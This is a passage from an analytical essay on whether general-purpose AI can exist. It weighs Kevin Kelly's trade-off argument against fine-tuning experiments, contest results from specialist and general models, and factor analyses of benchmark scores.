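Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to Kelly similarly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He argued that even if all five of Kelly's claims were true, superintelligence could still exist, because "it only needs to outperform us." His example is the centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, judge pitches, hit accurately and hit with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, so each is a better centre fielder than he is, even though the job has many dimensions. These players are also generalists of a sort. An Olympic sprinter would outrun most of them,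 but they would still be better centre fielders than Felten.

A reader objected in the comments that we know what skills a centre fielder needs, but understand the components of intelligence much less well. That makes it hard to be sure that a machine is ahead on all of them. Felten expected a long period in which machines would be better at some things and people at others, with machines surpassing people in one dimension after another.

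### What could still make Kelly right

Kelly's conclusion would follow if gaining breadth meant performing far worse on each task. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers whether this might be so. It dismisses the no-free-lunch theorems as uninteresting here, because an AI only needs to do well in almost all environments, rather than every one. But it suggests there might be a more general barrier. Institutions, and people with computers, are more general than individuals but still have blind spots, and the usual explanations for these might be symptoms of some deeper difficulty in generalising. If so, a general system could score 30 points on each task instead of 80. This can't be ruled out, but neither Kelly nor Hoel identifies a barrier that would have such a large effect.

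His forecast could also come true for economic reasons. If specialists were cheaper for every use, nobody would pay for a general system, even if engineers knew how to build one. Specialists will probably stay cheaper for simple jobs that come up billions of times, such as filtering spam. But this argument supports Kelly's forecast only if specialists are cheaper for almost every job, and many jobs combine several skills.

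Suppose a job requires both tasks in the table, and its score is the lower of the two task scores. Either specialist alone would score 5, the person 40 and the generalist 80. The two specialists together could score 95, but only if they lost nothing in passing work to each other. If misunderstandings lowered their score by more than 15 points, the generalist would win. A doctor, for instance, has to question a patient, read a scan and recommend a treatment. The meaning of the scan depends on what the patient said, so dividing these steps among three systems that each understood only one of them would be risky.

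Someone also has to choose the specialists and make sense of what they produce. Kaura expects people to do this at first, and then to build a general AI that does it better, because some problems are too complicated for human brains to piece together. A specialist is available only if somebody saw the need and had time to build it. When a new disease appears, the first doctors to treat it have to rely on what they learned from other diseases.

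## What general-purpose AI models show

When Kelly published his essay in 2017, engineers were building a separate AI system for almost every job. A program that translated French could not summarise a contract or write software. By late 2026 a single foundation model could do all three, and Kelly himself was calling the leading models generalists.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains how one model came to do so many jobs. Developers train it to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and training adjusts billions of numbers inside it to make the right word more likely. People wrote this text while arguing about politics, solving equations or recalling history, so a model that predicts it well has to reproduce the results of that thinking. Knowing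 some medicine, for example, helps to predict the end of "The doctor prescribed penicillin because". Researchers also found that they could phrase translation, summarising and many other jobs as questions, which the model answers one word at a time. As models grew and trained on more text, they got better at both prediction and these jobs.

One training run gives a developer a model that can do many tasks, without separate work on each one. But the model might still have to give up some skills to become excellent at others.

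### Whether training in one subject harms the others

After this first stage, developers usually train a model further on particular skills, which gives researchers a fairly direct test of Kelly's trade-off. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and the training program rewards those that reach the right answer.

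Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tried both on copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a mid-sized Chinese model, using only mathematics problems. They then tested the copies on twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), four of each of three kinds.

| Average score (%) | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
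| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, following instructions and other tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The table gives 51.0 where Huan and colleagues print 60.0, because the four scores they list average 51.0.) Reinforcement learning in mathematics helped everywhere. Imitation raised the average score on the other reasoning tasks, though it lowered the programming score. It more than halved the scores on tasks that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues found that imitation had changed the model's choice of words much more, while reinforcement learning had mainly changed words that structure an argument, such as "But" and "So".

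A later experiment makes reinforcement learning look less reliable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma on the same mathematics problems. The training raised Qwen's score on a planning test from 54.3% to 66.1% but lowered Gemma's from 69.3% to 65.0%. On a test of using software tools, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Since the same training helped one model and harmed the other on each test, getting better at mathematics does not always weaken a model's other skills.

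Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the strategies a model tends to use. After training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. The researchers propose that the model comes to rely on the strategies that worked in mathematics, which improves its performance on tasks that suit those strategies and worsens it on tasks that need different ones. This is close to Thorndike and Woodworth's conclusion about common elements in human learning.

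Some of the losses are probably superficial. After imitation training, both models scored 0.0% on HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up facts. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The models had most likely stopped answering in a form the test accepts. Some of the gains on conversation tests may be superficial in the same way.

In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic problems about liars and truth-tellers, and assorted puzzles. Training on science, logic or puzzles raised the mathematics score by 18 to 24 points, almost as much as the 26 points from training on mathematics. But training on other subjects raised the logic score by only 4 to 13 points, compared with 77 from training on logic. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's first stage of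 training had already included a lot of mathematics, so that further training of any kind brought out what it had learned.

Order mattered as well. A model that studied science and then mathematics saw its science score fall from 38.3% to 25.4%. Mixing the subjects worked much better:

| Score (%) | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each trained on one subject | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
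| One model trained on all three together | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

The generalist beat the specialists in two subjects and lost by about two points in the third. It had three sets of problems to learn from and each specialist had one, so this isn't the fixed-budget contest that Goldfeder and colleagues mean. The result also comes from a single small model. Still, Kelly's maxim predicts that the generalist would lose in all three subjects.

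Training a model in one field does not necessarily make it capable in another. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on mathematics failed at programming, and vice versa. Language models seem to have broad abilities mainly because developers train them on nearly everything.

### Contests between general models and specialists

In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialized AI systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 did the geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the two systems together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. A year later DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general language model, which read the problems in English and scored 35. OpenAI's model got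 the same score. Willison calls the Gemini entry a "custom research model" in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, so it was not quite the product the public used. DeepMind had also given it a collection of good solutions to learn from and some hints about olympiad problems.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a closer comparison in programming. OpenAI's general reasoning model o1 had a rating of 1673 on the contest site Codeforces. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI gave o1 extra training in programming to make a specialist called o1-ioi. Engineers split each problem into parts, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each part. A hand-designed procedure then grouped the programs that behaved alike and picked 50 to submit. These methods raised the Codeforces rating to 2214.

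Specialising worked, but OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached 2724 without the hand-designed procedure. On the 2024 olympiad problems, o3 scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, whereas o1-ioi had scored 213 with the same limit of 50 submissions. OpenAI had given o3 far more reinforcement learning, including plenty of programming, so the result shows how quickly a specialist's advantage can disappear, though not that a generalist beats a specialist on equal resources. A company that builds a specialist from a general model has to keep rebuilding it to stay ahead of newer general models.

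OpenAI stopped building special models for these contests. It entered general reasoning models in the 2025 informatics olympiad and finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). At that year's university programming finals, its models solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said in a statement quoted by Willison that they did so with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". At the 2026 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest for the world's best programmers, an OpenAI system scored 8,300 points and the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

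By October 2026 the informatics olympiad had become too easy to separate the best models. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a public leaderboard, lists Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 100% on three years of problems, although both ran inside an ordinary coding program not designed for contests. The 2026 problems came out after the developers had trained the models, so memorised answers can't explain the scores on those. The 46 models on the leaderboard differ mainly in strength and price. GPT-6 Astra costs $6.50 a problem, while GPT-6 Luna scores 56% for 20 cents. Kelly predicted a different kind of variety, in which each mind would have its own line of work.

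Mathematics and programming suit general models because a computer can check the answers and developers train the models heavily on both. Elsewhere, specialised systems are still well ahead. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures, and the AI models that forecast hurricanes learned from decades of weather records. Stockfish, the leading chess program, examines millions of positions a second, far more than a language model can by reasoning about moves in words.

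But people can't do these things either. No biologist can work out a protein's shape by reading its sequence, so biologists run AlphaFold, and a general model with access to a computer can run it too. General models also write small specialized programs for their own use. When it was unclear whether a fast program o3 had written for a contest was correct, o3 often wrote a second one that tried every possibility, which was slow but easy to get right, and compared the answers. The specialized systems in these fields support Kelly's point that a purpose-built machine does its own job best, but they don't show that a general model falls below human level.

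### The general factor in AI models

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI models as psychologists do in people, by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this with 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Krakauer notes that the figure is typically 40% to 60% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used 156 models and ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

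A dominant factor in benchmark scores does not show that AI models are more general than people. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which alone makes scores rise together. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. He also points out that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. If one company cleans up its copy more carefully, its model may improve on every benchmark, even if the benchmarks draw on unrelated skills. Model size has a similar effect, and Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies mostly reflects it.

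All of this also weakens the evidence against trade-offs. A bigger training budget can raise all of a model's scores and hide a trade-off, as a good education can in people. The positive correlations suggest only that any trade-off between skills is small compared with the differences in resources between models. The samples also exclude specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which would fit Kelly's prediction best, because they can't answer general-knowledge questions.

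Krakauer thinks he has found trade-offs underneath the general factor. Once he removed it, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24, and he infers that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But simple arithmetic predicts nearly the same number. His factor gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. What remains must then add up to about zero for every model, just as nobody can be above their own average in everything. If the remainders vary equally on all five benchmarks, then

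$$5s^2 + 20\,\bar{r}\,s^2 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar{r} = -\tfrac{1}{4}$$

where

- $s^2$ is the variance of the remainders on each benchmark;
- $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation between the remainders on two different benchmarks;
- 20 is the number of ordered pairs of different benchmarks.

An average of −0.24 is therefore not evidence of a trade-off. The individual correlations are more informative. Relative to their overall level, models that do unusually well in competition mathematics also tend to do unusually well in advanced science and badly in school arithmetic. These differences in profile, like those between a scientist and an accountant, don't imply that a model lost one skill by gaining another.

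The "fall" in Krakauer's title is based on a separate comparison using four benchmarks. The factor's share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among the four that came after September 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. He suggests that reasoning models are starting to make different abilities less correlated. That is plausible, but four models are too few to show it, as he acknowledges. When he randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models in the middle group, the first factor still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty, and it would do so more often with only four models.

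### What counts as one mind

Kelly could answer that today's general models are many specialised minds combined in one system. Several leading models use a design called mixture of experts. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3, for instance, contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each word or piece of a word.

The name "expert" is misleading, though. An expert of this kind can't do any job alone, because its output means nothing without the model's other layers. It also may not specialize in a subject. The French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model and found no obvious experts in biology or philosophy. Developers train all the experts together on a single task, so the experts are more like groups of cells in one brain than members of a profession. Even if each expert had its own subject, the whole model could still have human-range generality, just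 as a person could if the mind consists of modules.

Teams of models are a harder case. OpenAI's entry at the 2025 university finals combined GPT-5 with an experimental model, and it needed the experimental model for the last problem. But GPT-5 alone solved 11 problems, as many as the best human team. A group of generalists like this is very different from a group of specialists who could do little without one another.

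Tools raise a similar problem. A novice who copies Stockfish's moves could beat Magnus Carlsen, yet nobody would call the novice a great chess player. Krakauer, however, compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. A fair test would probably give the model and the person the same tools. The model would still have to decide which tool to use and how to interpret the result, which is a large part of most professional jobs.

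The models' uneven abilities are a more serious problem for anyone who calls them general. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a game in which the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and loses points for reopening boxes that can't contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it was given only a picture of the boxes and 0.99 when it was also given a text description, although the text added no information. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on an easy picture version, and its score varied widely across three identical runs. Eleven people averaged 0.96 on that version without the record of past moves that the models had. On pattern puzzles, the people did worse with text, solving about 81% of the puzzles as pictures and only 44% as strings of symbols. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better with pictures.

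Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect this unevenness to last. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it can handle. On this definition, generality is a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions. They doubt that "general intelligence" names a unified capacity in people or in machines, and they would drop the usual sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

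Much of this is close to Kelly's view, but they don't share his conclusion that general-purpose minds are impossible. They think a bizarre mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, doesn't disprove a machine's general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't disprove ours. A high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that a machine has general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single score for general intelligence would be arbitrary, because someone has to decide how much each kind of task counts, and an equally reasonable choice could give a very different result. They still grant that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". By the same reasoning, GPT-5 is much broader than AlphaFold. Comparing a current general model with a person is harder, because the model can answer far more questions about law, medicine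 and programming, while the person is better with pictures and can work with their hands. Which of them is more general depends on how much each of these abilities counts.
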